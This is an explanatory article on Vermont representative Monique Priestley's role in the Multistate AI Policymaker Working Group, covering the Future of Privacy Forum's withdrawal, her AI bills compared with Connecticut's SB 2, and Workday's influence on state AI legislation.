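# Monique Priestley and the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group

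## What was the working group, and why did its convener leave?

The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group was a bipartisan group of American state lawmakers who began meeting in September 2023 to learn about artificial intelligence and make their states' AI bills more alike. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, chaired it. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank, convened the meetings until 25 February 2025, when it withdrew after weeks of attacks from opponents of state AI regulation.

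Monique Priestley was one of the lawmakers who took part. She is a Democrat from Bradford who has represented the Orange-2 district in the Vermont House since 2023, and she is clerk of the House Committee on Commerce and Economic Development. Her Vermont Legislature biography, *Representative Monique Priestley*, lists 24 years of work in technology, including a post as director of digital at a Seattle education-software company.

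### Why states wrote AI law, and what the bills contained

State legislators took up AI because they expected little from Congress. "I have zero faith in the federal government actually doing anything," the Texas Republican Giovanni Capriglione told an audience in October 2023, according to Pluribus News' *Absent federal action, states consider AI laws*. His experience came from data privacy, where Congress had passed no general statute and states wrote their own (Colorado in 2021, Connecticut in 2022, Texas in 2023). Capriglione thought the states had waited too long. By 2024 state lawmakers were introducing more than 700 AI bills a year. FPF's chief executive, Polonetsky (2025), cited that figure in *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation* as a sign of what was coming.

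Companies feared a patchwork of state laws so different that a firm operating nationally would find it hard to comply with all of them. Matt Lenz of BSA, a software trade group, said that fifty standards would make things "very difficult", according to Axios' *California leads the country in AI regulation* (2023). It is less certain how heavy the burden is in practice. Keir Lamont, who ran FPF's work on US legislation, said in Axios' *Notes from inside the policy patchwork* (2024) that most companies can build a single compliance operation to cover the variations among state privacy laws. But Lamont also noted that those laws were closely aligned, and this was partly because many states had started from the same Washington State bill. If anything, then, the fairly comfortable experience with privacy laws is an argument for coordinating early on AI.

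Most of the general AI bills dealt with automated decisions about people. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), FPF's own survey, found this to be the most common approach, and the terms used in these bills recur in every dispute about the working group. A consequential decision is one that greatly affects a person's life, such as a decision about a job, a loan, housing or medical care. The developer is the company that builds the AI system, such as a firm that sells résumé-screening software, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on people, such as a hospital that hires with that software. Most of these bills give both duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful or unjustified worse treatment of a protected group that results from an automated system.

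The main tool is the impact assessment, a report on a system's purpose, data and risks. The company that makes or uses the system usually writes it. The state attorney general is normally responsible for enforcement. A private right of action would let individuals sue as well, and the advocacy group EPIC (2025) pressed the working group to include one.

### From privacy bills to 200 lawmakers

Maroney traced the group to conversations with Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator who was working on Colorado's privacy bill while Maroney worked on Connecticut's. They compared notes on privacy, how bills were getting passed, and whether companies could comply with them. Maroney told a conference of AI governance professionals in late 2023 that legislators otherwise get stuck in their own "state silo", according to IAPP, the association that organised the conference.

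Priestley and dozens of other lawmakers said in a December 2024 open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, that they had been "working together since 2022", but the group first met in September 2023. They were probably counting from the informal contacts among a few sponsors of privacy bills that preceded the group. Priestley only entered the Vermont House in 2023, so the phrase cannot be literally true of everyone who signed.

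Maroney described plans for the formal group to a reporter in May 2023, and several lawmakers asked FPF to act as facilitator. In August they announced the effort at a national summit in Indianapolis, aiming to develop legislation with unified language, according to Axios' *State lawmakers want tougher regulation of AI technology* (2023). By the first meeting on 14 September, more than 60 legislators from nearly 30 states had joined. That session introduced them to AI, generative AI and their uses. At that point, Maroney expected the group to meet online every other week for another four or five sessions, as Pluribus News' *AI spurs huddle of lawmakers from more than half of states* reported.

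The group kept growing. By late 2023 Maroney put its size at about 100, but that figure included legislative staff, so it is hard to compare with the 60 legislators in September. On 21 October 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) announced that the group had passed 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. This was FPF's first formal announcement of the group, which had been meeting for more than a year. Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* attributed the growth to the urgency legislators felt in the absence of a federal law. In the same article, Maroney said the tech industry had told lawmakers "loud and clear" that it disliked a patchwork of state laws, and that starting together would let states agree on common concepts and definitions while each tailored its own bill.

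### How the group worked

Any state senator, representative or public official could join, along with their current staff. A steering committee chose the topics, the agenda and the speakers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, a page of questions and answers about the group, this committee had eleven members:

| Affiliation | Steering committee members |
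|---|---|
| Democratic legislators (7) | James Maroney (Connecticut, chair), Robert Rodriguez (Colorado), Katie Fry Hester (Maryland), Steve Elkins and Kristin Bahner (Minnesota), Kristen Gonzalez (New York), Michelle Maldonado (Virginia) |
| Republican legislators (3) | Shelley Hughes (Alaska), Fiona McFarland (Florida), Giovanni Capriglione (Texas) |
| State official (1) | Maureen Mahoney (California Privacy Protection Agency) |

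Priestley was not on the steering committee. It was bipartisan, but Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than two to one. FPF published only the names of the committee's members, so outsiders cannot check whether the same was true of the full membership.

Meetings alternated between open sessions, where outside experts gave presentations and joined roundtable discussions, and closed sessions, where lawmakers and their staff could talk candidly among themselves. FPF supplied the administrative platform and helped the steering committee find speakers from industry, universities, civil society and regulators. FPF's corporate members had no standing access to the group, though the steering committee could invite one of them to speak as an expert.

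The group's sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which ordinarily means that participants may use what they hear in a meeting but may not say who said it. FPF described a stricter practice, in which participants did not share detailed information about the conversations outside the session, even with other FPF staff. As a result, the most direct evidence of what a particular member argued for is unavailable.

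The group's public position on model bills, which are draft laws for several states to copy or adapt, changed. In October 2023 its members were working towards a bill template with shared definitions, and Maroney told Axios of hopes to "develop some good model legislation". A year later, according to FPF's page, the group did "not aim to advance specific policies" and endorsed no model bill. Members, including those on the steering committee, could still file bills or publish their own model drafts, but such a draft implied no endorsement by anyone else.

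This rule protected members who disagreed with a draft, but the group did work on particular bills. Maroney had written Connecticut's 2024 bill with the working group's help, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024). The bill failed in Connecticut and then became the model for Colorado's AI Act, the first state law of its type.

On 27 January 2025 the group held two live-streamed hearings on its members' drafts. One covered a framework for high-risk AI based on the work of Maroney and Rodriguez, and the other covered Capriglione's Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. The programme, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group* (2025), gave each speaker five minutes, with up to ten more for lawmakers' questions. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America spoke, and the federation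 complained in its newsletter, *CFA Privacy & AI Update #2* (2025), that the "vast majority" of those invited represented industry and wanted weaker bills. Industry's majority was smaller in the programme, where eight of the fifteen listed speakers came from companies or their trade associations and five from consumer, digital-rights or labour organisations.

### The case against the Future of Privacy Forum

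The loudest criticism came from free-market writers, who said FPF was promoting heavy regulation while claiming to be neutral. They criticized the Texas bill most, because its sponsor was a Republican and technology companies had moved to the state in search of lighter rules. On 24 January 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, confronted FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media about FPF's role in the bills. Polonetsky replied that FPF was a "neutral facilitator". The exchange appears in a news report, which the R Street Institute excerpted as *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*.

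Critics also objected to FPF's federal funding. A writer for UnHerd counted $1.7 million in grants to FPF under the Biden administration: $1 million from the State Department, half a million from the National Science Foundation and the rest from the Department of Energy. The writer also reported that FPF had just removed wording about Biden's AI executive order and "equity" from its website. In a February opinion piece for Fox News, the investor Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, put the federal total at nearly $5 million over three fiscal years. He also argued that large technology companies would gain most from the bills, because they could afford the compliance work and start-ups could not.

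Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, made the most detailed case. In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, Ball (2025) named twelve states considering bills much like Colorado's law and argued that so many similar texts could not have arisen by chance. He wrote that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced such a bill. The bills often used identical language, FPF's staff had written broadly supportive articles about them, and legislators had publicly thanked those staff. Ball saw this as a route by which European technology law reached American statehouses. He expected compliance to be expensive, citing a pre-ChatGPT estimate for the EU's AI Act of roughly 5 to 15 per cent of a company's spending on AI. He also thought existing civil rights and consumer protection law could punish discrimination after it happened.

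Ball's textual evidence is good. Virginia's bill exempted systems that "perform a narrow procedural task" or "improve the result of a previously completed human activity", and both phrases are in the AI Act, so somebody had copied them. But the shared wording does not show who, and Ball conceded that it was impossible to say who had led the effort. His point about the steering committee is also looser than it sounds. Four of the committee's ten legislators came from Alaska, Florida and Minnesota, which are missing from his list of states with such bills that year, and about half of the states on the list had nobody on the committee. Legislators often copy each other's bills, and Maroney and Rodriguez were openly offering theirs.

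FPF was nonetheless a participant in the policy debate as well as a facilitator. In their survey, Rice and colleagues wrote that FPF had helped convene the group and had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". FPF also named Tatiana Rice, the survey's lead author, as the contact for experts who wanted to address the working group. In June 2024 Maroney, the group's chair, joined the leadership council of FPF's new Center for Artificial Intelligence, an advisory role, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *State Senator James Maroney Joins Leadership Council of Future of Privacy Forum* (2024). Before the January attacks began, Polonetsky had denied that FPF drafted bills, and none of this amounts to drafting them.

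### Withdrawal, inquiry and pause

Polonetsky answered the critics on 25 February 2025 in a statement on the Future of Privacy Forum's website. He wrote that over 90 per cent of FPF's funding came from the private sector and that its government grants paid for work on cross-border data flows and privacy-enhancing technologies. He said FPF had neither sought nor received grant money for the multistate group or any other work on state legislation. He also said FPF did not want European-style regulation in American states and had played no role in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had written with the help of a conservative group, the Texas Public Policy Foundation. Polonetsky defended the working group as bipartisan and led by lawmakers, but announced that FPF would stop supporting it so that "misperceptions" about the group would not damage FPF's wider reputation.

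The denial about Texas is accurate if it refers to writing or backing the bill. The statement's phrase "any role" is a little strong, because John Verdi, an FPF vice-president, was scheduled to open both of the January hearings at which the group took comments on the bill.

The Senate inquiry, the best-known attack on FPF, cannot have caused the withdrawal because it came six weeks later. On 7 April, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), wrote to Polonetsky demanding documents by 21 April. He wanted the names of FPF staff who had worked with the group since January 2024 and a list of its meetings with every participant's name and title. Providing that list would have ended the confidentiality that members had been promised. Cruz also asked which web pages FPF had changed since the November 2024 election.

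Cruz had good evidence for the last point. FPF had announced its federal grants in February 2024 under a headline about advancing the White House executive order on AI. After Donald Trump revoked the order, the headline referred to "Privacy Enhancing Technologies & AI" instead, and the references to equity were gone. Cruz's letter gave no evidence that the grants had paid for the working group. He wrote only that "one wonders" how far the money had influenced FPF's work in the states. The National Science Foundation award he cited was for a research network on privacy-preserving data sharing, which fits Polonetsky's account of what the grants were for. In its press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, the Senate Commerce Committee called FPF "a key player" in the creation of the Texas bill, without citing any evidence or mentioning FPF's denial.

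Later that April, Maroney told Privacy Daily that the group was "on pause" (*Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills*). He said that FPF had been "purely providing administrative support" and that the group would continue once a new organisation took over as convener. By then, Virginia's governor had vetoed that state's bill, and the Texas draft had become much narrower.

The members kept working together. In May several of them were preparing an open letter against a US House proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and Hester was asking the Republicans who had signed the December letter to sign this one too, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). That September Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy started a State AI Policy Forum for legislators, and Priestley joined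 its steering committee.

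## What did Priestley do in the group and its successors?

The strongest evidence that Priestley took part in the working group is her signature on its December 2024 open letter. She also introduced a Vermont version of the group's best-known bill, introduced a much stricter bill a year later, and took leading posts in two national bodies that other organisations set up after FPF withdrew. What she argued for in the working group's meetings is unknown.

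### The open letter

IAPP published the letter on 12 December 2024 with 62 signatures from 32 states. Priestley and Brian Cina, another member of the Vermont House, were the only signatories from Vermont. Nine of the ten legislators on the steering committee signed (Fiona McFarland of Florida did not), but fewer than a third of the group's 200-odd lawmakers did.

The signatories agreed that strong consumer privacy laws should be the basis of state AI policy, that people have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about them, and that humans must be able to oversee systems that make important decisions or manage critical infrastructure. They planned to release draft model bills by the beginning of January 2025 and take comments in online sessions, and they repeated the group's no-endorsement rule. Outsiders did not always respect that rule. A speaker in Tech Policy Press'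 *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate* called Capriglione's Texas draft "basically a version of the multi-state working group bill", although the group had no bill of its own.

Lawmakers who disagreed about most of the hard questions could endorse these principles. Priestley's second bill took strong positions on three questions the letter left open: who should enforce an AI law, whether individuals could sue, and whether anyone outside a company should check its systems.

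Priestley was already pressing the principle about privacy in Vermont. In the second half of 2024 she said in *Monique Priestley and Debbie Reynolds*, an episode of "The Data Diva" Talks Privacy Podcast, that Vermont could not do AI bills until it had a privacy law, because AI systems rely on people's data. She was not necessarily the source of the principle, since the group itself had grown out of work on privacy bills.

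### What she has told interviewers

No known public account describes Priestley's contribution to the group's confidential meetings, but in interviews she has described working with its leaders outside them. In 2023 the chair of her committee wanted to base Vermont's privacy bill on Connecticut's, so Priestley asked Maroney what he had done in his bill and what he wished he could have done. He put her in touch with advocates, people from industry and his advisers. She also talked to Maroney and Rodriguez about AI. She told the "The Data Diva" Talks Privacy Podcast that their experience "sounded like" a lobbying fight ten times harder than the one over privacy. She knew of "20 or so states" that were talking about acting together, and for the next session she planned to introduce a privacy bill early and then run with "a multi state AI bill".

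Priestley gave more detail in November 2025 on a podcast from Red Clover Advisors, a privacy consultancy. She said lawmakers in different states were lending each other expert witnesses, working on definitions together and sharing news of what lobbyists were doing. They spoke online and at conferences, and many of them sat on the same task forces. She could easily have been describing the working group, but she did not name it, and by then she belonged to several other bodies that fit the description equally well.

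Her official Vermont Legislature biography also omits the working group, though it lists three other national posts on AI policy. The omission may not mean much, because ordinary members of the group had no title.

### H.710 and the Connecticut draft

Priestley and twelve co-sponsors introduced their first bill on automated decisions, the Vermont Legislature's *H.710* (2024), on 9 January 2024. Connecticut's SB 2, which Maroney wrote with the working group's help, came later, in a legislative session that opened that February.

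Priestley's own account suggests otherwise. She told the "The Data Diva" Talks Privacy Podcast that one of her three AI bills that year was "a kind of a copy" of an early draft of SB 2. She did not give its number, but it was most likely H.710. She said another bill covered employee monitoring and automated decisions, and the third covered liability for AI. The third must be the Vermont Legislature's *H.711* (2024).

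H.710 and SB 2 define the systems they cover in nearly identical terms. In the first committee text of SB 2, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a system is high-risk if it makes a consequential decision or is a "controlling factor" in making one. This definition covers a tool only if its output dominates the decision. If an employer used software to score 500 applicants, and a manager then interviewed the top twenty and hired one, the employer could argue that the manager made the decision and the score was only one factor. If a court agreed, the law would not cover the software, even though it had eliminated 480 people.

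H.710 is the clearest sign of the working group's influence on Vermont legislation, though Priestley may not have received the draft at a meeting, since she was already in direct contact with Maroney. It was not unusual for her to start from somebody else's text. She said on the same podcast that an outside organisation had "basically drafted" her liability bill, and she has often pointed out that few state legislators have staff.

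The bill went to the House Committee on Commerce and Economic Development the day it was introduced and advanced no further. The committee held no meeting on it and heard no witnesses.

### H.340, a much stricter bill

By late 2024 Priestley was asking what state laws might contain "when we're not scrambling to just copy each other". Her next bill, the Vermont Legislature's *H.340* (2025), reached the House on 25 February 2025, which happened to be the day FPF left the working group. It has the same general purpose as SB 2 but differs on nearly every point that companies and consumer groups disagree on.

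| | Connecticut SB 2 (first committee text, 2024) | Vermont H.340 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a controlling factor in one | Any system that uses AI, statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation for use in a consequential decision |
| Main duty of developers and deployers | Take reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination | Do not use, sell or share a system that produces algorithmic discrimination |
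| Checks on the system | Impact assessment by the deployer or its contractor, and a yearly review | Independent audit before deployment, six months after it, and then at least every 18 months |
| Who sees the results | The attorney general, on request | The attorney general in every case, and the public through an online database |
| What the affected person gets | Notice and a plain description of the system | Notice, the main reasons for the decision, and an appeal to a human reviewer |
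| Who can enforce it | The attorney general only | The attorney general and consumers harmed by a violation |

The most important difference may be in the main duty. Under SB 2, a company that completed the required documents and procedures would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to rebut that presumption. H.340 has no such presumption, so a company that completed all its paperwork would still break the law if its system discriminated. H.340 also drops the word "unjustified" from SB 2's definition of algorithmic discrimination, and covers any difference in treatment or impact that disfavours a person because of a protected characteristic. Read literally, that could make a lender liable for an accurate credit model that approved fewer people from one ethnic group, whatever the lender's business reason for using it.

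A developer could sell a system only after it had passed an audit. The auditor could not have done other work for the company in the previous twelve months, have a financial interest in it, or use an automated decision system to help with the audit. SB 2, by contrast, let the deployer assess its own system and exempted the resulting document from Connecticut's freedom of information law.

All this would cost money, and H.340 has no exemption for small deployers. A landlord who used a tenant-screening score would share responsibility for the audit with the company that sold the score. The bill lets them decide by contract who pays, but a small landlord has little bargaining power with a national screening company. This is awkward for Priestley, who runs small-business planning classes and has repeatedly said she does not want to hurt small firms.

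H.340 makes a violation an unfair and deceptive act under Vermont's Consumer Protection Act and gives harmed consumers every remedy in that Act. Priestley has explained that the Act already includes a private right of action. SB 2's first committee text expressly ruled out private lawsuits and, for the first year, required the attorney general to give companies sixty days to fix any violation that could be fixed.

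A later committee draft of SB 2 from the Connecticut General Assembly added the state's consumer protection commissioner as a second enforcer, but covered only systems built and marketed, or substantially modified, for consequential decisions. It might not have covered an employer who used a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. The Senate passed SB 2 by 24 votes to 12 on 24 April 2024, according to LegiScan, but it later failed. SB 2 was broader than H.340 in one respect, because its committee texts also put duties on the makers of generative AI.

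H.340 keeps much of the older text. Its list of protected characteristics follows SB 2's almost item by item, including "limited proficiency in the English language", and adds sexual orientation, gender identity and immigration status. Its three exceptions to algorithmic discrimination (self-testing, efforts to widen a pool of applicants, and private clubs) match those in the later committee draft. Priestley could have taken this wording from SB 2 or from one of the bills descended from it.

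The stricter parts of H.340 resemble what consumer advocates wanted. EPIC had urged the working group to adopt broad definitions without loopholes and a private right of action, and the bill has both. But Priestley could have heard these ideas outside the working group, since EPIC had backed her privacy bill in 2024 and gave her an award the same year.

H.340 got no further than H.710. The Vermont Legislature's page for H.340 lists no action after its referral to the commerce committee, where Priestley is clerk. BillTrack50's *VT H0341* (2025) marks her companion bill on "inherently dangerous" AI systems as dead on 29 May 2026. H.340 was in the same two-year session, so it almost certainly died at the same time.

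### A coalition on data brokers

The best-documented case of Priestley leading lawmakers from other states concerns data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information about people they usually have no dealings with. In June 2025 a gunman killed a Minnesota lawmaker and her husband. He allegedly had a list of people-search websites in his car. Legislators who knew Priestley had worked on data broker bills began calling and texting her to ask where to start.

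Priestley convened an online meeting of just under 40 people from at least 25 states, as she recounted in The Record's *An inside look into how a coalition of state legislators*. Kristin Bahner of Minnesota, a member of the working group's steering committee, told the others that the gunman had come to her house while she was out. Priestley said she had once bought the home addresses of everyone on her committee for 95 cents, in the time it took a colleague to ask a witness a question.

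The participants discussed laws that would create a public register of data brokers, let people have all brokers delete their data with a single request, and let judges and police officers have their addresses removed from people-search sites. Fifteen states expressed immediate interest. Priestley followed up with Bahner and with Steve Elkins, the other Minnesotan on the steering committee. She told The Record that she had worked on AI and privacy bills closely with, "or adjacent to", many of the people on the call. So her contacts from that work were still useful after the working group had paused, although the new effort had a different subject and she was leading it.

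Priestley also gave her clearest explanation of why states should coordinate, saying that shared frameworks and definitions help both legislators, many of whom are part-time, and the companies that have to comply. About four months later, she sounded less patient on the Red Clover Advisors podcast. She described the demand for consistency with every other state as a main line of attack for lobbyists, and replied that technology keeps changing. She was revising her own bills about every two weeks.

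These positions are compatible if she wants states to develop new language together and objects only to being held to what other states have already passed. But they are still in some tension, because the definitions will not stay shared for long if each state keeps improving its own.

### The State AI Policy Forum

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy held the first session of its State AI Policy Forum on 26 September 2025. Much of the design was familiar, with a steering committee of legislators who would guide the choice of topics and sessions held under the Chatham House Rule (Kshirsagar, 2025, *The State AI Policy Forum*). But a university hosted the forum, legislators and their staff could attend only by invitation, and the focus was to be on "knowledge building rather than outcomes".

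Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* called the forum a "new multi-state legislative group" that would offer lawmakers a fresh start. The forum is a successor in that it does similar work, but neither Princeton nor Pluribus News described it as the new convener that Maroney had said the working group was waiting for.

Priestley sits on the forum's steering committee, which gives her a say in what the members study. She had no such position in the working group. Because of the confidentiality rule, her seat adds little to what outsiders can learn about her views.

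### The Future Caucus task force

Her most visible post is co-chair of a task force run by Future Caucus, a nonprofit that brings together young politicians from both parties. The task force launched on 21 July 2025, with Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, as the other co-chair (Future Caucus, 2025). Fiefia, a former Google employee, sponsored an online privacy bill in his first session, according to KSL's *Utah lawmaker to lead national task force on AI policy*. Future Caucus' *Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy* (2025) listed the full membership in October, six Democrats and six Republicans.

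Four of the task force's twelve members had signed the working group's open letter: Priestley, Alex Bores of New York, DeAndrea Salvador of North Carolina and Brianna Titone of Colorado. All four are Democrats. The task force brought Priestley together with six Republicans, none of whom had signed. Fiefia was not yet in office when the letter came out.

Austin Jenkins, a reporter for Pluribus News, asked the co-chairs why lawmakers needed another group when the multistate group and a National Conference of State Legislatures task force already existed. Priestley answered that there was "a different vibe" among younger people who were often new to their statehouses, and that she hoped to bridge the gaps between the existing groups (Jenkins 2025, *Q&A*). She was well placed to do this because she also belonged to the National Conference's task force and the Princeton steering committee. Her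 answer was about people and contacts, and she did not name a policy question that the other groups had neglected.

Jenkins also suggested to them that Republican states preferred lighter regulation while Democratic states wanted duties on both developers and deployers. Priestley thought the division was largely artificial: "It's really more of the lobbying and messaging that's pitting us against each other." She said the rules she proposed for developers were often meant to encourage "innovation by the little guys".

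There is some evidence for this. Two weeks earlier, Jenkins (2025) had reported that three new super PACs, two funded by Meta and one by the wider AI industry, might together spend more than $100 million through the 2026 elections, much of it on state races and policy fights. Priestley and Fiefia responded jointly that America would win on AI by earning public trust, "not by steamrolling statehouses". Priestley has also said that one organisation in Vermont gave the same talking points to many local trade associations, and that some of their representatives later admitted they had never read her privacy bill.

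But lobbying cannot account for the whole disagreement, because two legislators could differ over whom to regulate and how without a lobbyist's influence. In the same interview, Fiefia said that Utah preferred to regulate deployers rather than developers because it saw the AI race happening among deployers. H.340 would have regulated both and provided for audits and private lawsuits.

The co-chairs do agree that states should be free to legislate. After the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, Priestley called it "reckless" in an opinion piece for Vermont readers, *AI Doesn't Wait. States Can't Either*. She wrote that state legislators across the country were coordinating and sharing legal analysis, and that she worked closely with them through her posts with Future Caucus, Princeton and the National Conference. She gave no examples of what that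 work had produced.

The task force's prospectus, Future Caucus' *National Task Force on State AI Policy* (2025), said that members would co-author a "Bipartisan State AI Policy Memo", and the October announcement said that the memo would set out core principles and operational strategies. Fiefia was more cautious in his interview with Jenkins that day. Asked what the group might accomplish, he said of specific policy recommendations, "Maybe, maybe not." On 28 July 2026, a year after the launch, the task force's page on the Future Caucus website listed its members and aims, but no memo.

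## Did the coordination favour bills that industry wanted?

It did in part. Several of the first bills, including Maroney's own, contained wording that closely matched a draft from Workday, a large maker of human-resources software. Maroney and Rodriguez soon replaced the wording that critics disliked most, and trade associations still opposed the revised bills. It is unclear how much of the matching wording spread through the working group.

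### The Workday model bill

The charge comes from *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, which The Record published in March 2024. The Record had obtained a confidential model bill that Workday was circulating among state lawmakers and their aides, and found closely similar language in bills from six states, not including Vermont: New York and Washington (both introduced on 8 January 2024), Connecticut and Rhode Island (7 February), Illinois (8 February) and California (15 February).

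More than half of the Fortune 500 use Workday's software. Some of that software helps employers screen job applicants, so the company had a direct interest in how states regulated such tools. Its vice-president for corporate affairs, Chandler Morse, told Maryland lawmakers in October 2023 that he was in "active" discussions in at least five state capitals. Maroney confirmed that Workday's executives had sent him their model bill and that he had considered its ideas. On 1 March 2024 another Workday executive presented the company's approach to the working group.

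That presentation cannot explain the six bills, because their sponsors had introduced all of them by the middle of February. Workday had other ways to reach legislators. Clyde Shavers, who sponsored the Washington bill, said he had worked on it with Workday and other technology companies, and had also talked to a legislator in California. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who sponsored the California bill, quoted Morse in her press release as saying Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development". Only two of the six states, Connecticut and New York, had a legislator on the working group's steering committee. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island, so legislators there may have copied another state's bill.

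Workday's link to Maroney is better documented than its link to the group. The Record found that key language in his bill matched Workday's nearly word for word, and other group members were using his drafts.

### The "controlling factor" test

Critics objected most to how the bills defined the tools they would cover. Workday's version covered only tools that a company had specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, to be the controlling factor in a consequential decision.

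In the earlier example of software that ranks 500 job applicants, the employer could be a retailer whose manager interviews the top twenty and never opens the other 480 applications. The vendor says in its brochure that the software aids human recruiters and is not designed to control any decision. The retailer points out that the manager had the final say. Both companies conclude that the law does not apply to them, so the retailer writes no impact assessment and does not tell the applicants about the software. A rejected applicant who does not know about the ranking cannot challenge that conclusion, and the attorney general is unlikely to know about the ranking either.

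The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital-rights group, made this argument in testimony on Connecticut's SB 2 on 29 February, the day before Workday's presentation. It wanted the bill to cover any system that "makes, or assists in making" a consequential decision. It pointed out that civil rights law generally applies whenever an unlawful factor influenced a decision, even if other factors mattered more. A court might well decide that the retailer's ranking was the controlling factor in practice, but only if somebody found out about the ranking and brought a case.

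New York City's law on hiring software offers some evidence of what happens when employers decide for themselves whether a law covers them. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Rice and colleagues cite an investigation of 391 employers in the city, of whom only 18 had posted the required audit reports and 13 the required notices. Scherer (2024), in *Regulating Robo-Bosses*, blamed the law's failure on weak definitions, transparency rules and enforcement. The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, since an employer that posts nothing may not use such software, may believe it is exempt, or may be breaking the law.

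Companies reasonably worried that a law covering everything that "facilitates" a decision could cover calculators, spreadsheets and scheduling software. Workday argued that lawmakers should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person uses its suggestions and takes responsibility for the result. That distinction makes sense when the person has the time and information to disagree with the software. The retailer's manager had neither for the 480 applicants whose files stayed closed, and the wording quoted in The Record set no standard for human review.

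### Audits and lawsuits

The bills relied on companies' own impact assessments, while critics wanted independent audits. The Center for Democracy & Technology told Connecticut's legislators that some vendors had published misleading assessments, either by selecting favourable data or by giving an outside reviewer only part of what the reviewer needed. It also pointed out that SB 2 required companies to describe the discrimination risks they found but did not require them to fix those risks.

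Workday called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool". The lack of agreed auditing methods was also a practical argument for them. Rice and colleagues warned that inconsistent audits could be ineffective, and noted criticism that New York City's law required unreliable statistical measures.

Industry influence may go back further than Workday's draft. In 2021 BSA, the software trade group, published a framework that urged states to separate the duties of developers and deployers and to require impact assessments for high-risk systems, according to Pluribus News. The working group first met two years later, and its leading members' bills had exactly this structure. The resemblance does not prove that the legislators took it from BSA, and there is a good reason to separate the two roles, since a developer often cannot see how its customers use a system.

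The third dispute was about lawsuits. Workday's model gave workers no private right of action, and critics said the bills it inspired didn't either. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told The Record that most people expect to be able to sue over discrimination at work. Workday answered that lawsuits would leave the rules to judges with little technical expertise and produce inconsistent results, according to *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024), an Associated Press report. The company endorsed California's bill after a provision that let individuals sue was removed.

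The critics were wrong about at least one of the six bills. The Illinois General Assembly's *Automated Decision Tools Act* (2024) used the "controlling factor" test, but it would have let people sue from 2027 if a tool's discrimination caused them actual harm. It would also have prohibited employers and other deployers from using a tool that resulted in algorithmic discrimination, which was stricter than the duty of reasonable care in Maroney's bill. A bill could evidently share much of Workday's language and still contain provisions Workday opposed.

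People would also have kept their rights under older laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, was already suing Workday in federal court in California, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability and that he had been turned down for more than 100 jobs. Workday said the case had no merit. An applicant can bring such a case only if they know which software screened them, so the argument about lawsuits depends partly on which tools a law covers.

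### Opposition from both sides

Maroney denied working for the industry. In April 2024 he complained about articles accusing him and Capriglione of "pedaling industry-written bills" while the industry was spending money to defeat those bills. The Consumer Technology Association had bought advertisements and built a website against them. Maroney said that people from industry, universities and civil society had all contributed.

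The campaign shows that some of the industry opposed the bills, but Workday may still have had influence, because companies have different interests. A large supplier that sells to employers in every state may gain from uniform rules it can easily follow, while other companies may prefer no rules. A trade association can also oppose a bill while trying to weaken it in case it passes.

Bedayn and colleagues reported that the Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, opposed the state's bill because it relied on companies to report their own problems. The federation's representative, Kjersten Forseth, said this gave large companies "an extra boot to push down on a worker or consumer". Free-market writers later attacked FPF for the opposite reason, saying the bills regulated too much.

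### How far did Workday's wording spread?

The best test of the charge is *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Brown University and the ACLU. It compared 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with three model bills, one each from Workday, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group.

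The researchers split each text into sentences and ignored any shorter than ten words. A program then measured how many characters it would have to insert or delete to turn one sentence into another. They called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 per cent or more for similarity.

| Model bill | Similar bills, 2023 | Similar bills, 2024 | Similar bills, 2025 (to mid-April) |
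|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The number of bills resembling Workday's fell markedly in 2025. The short year probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because bills resembling the Lawyers' Committee model increased over the same months. The researchers thought press coverage and advocacy against the Workday draft might have contributed. But all these numbers are small, and the ACLU was itself one of the draft's critics.

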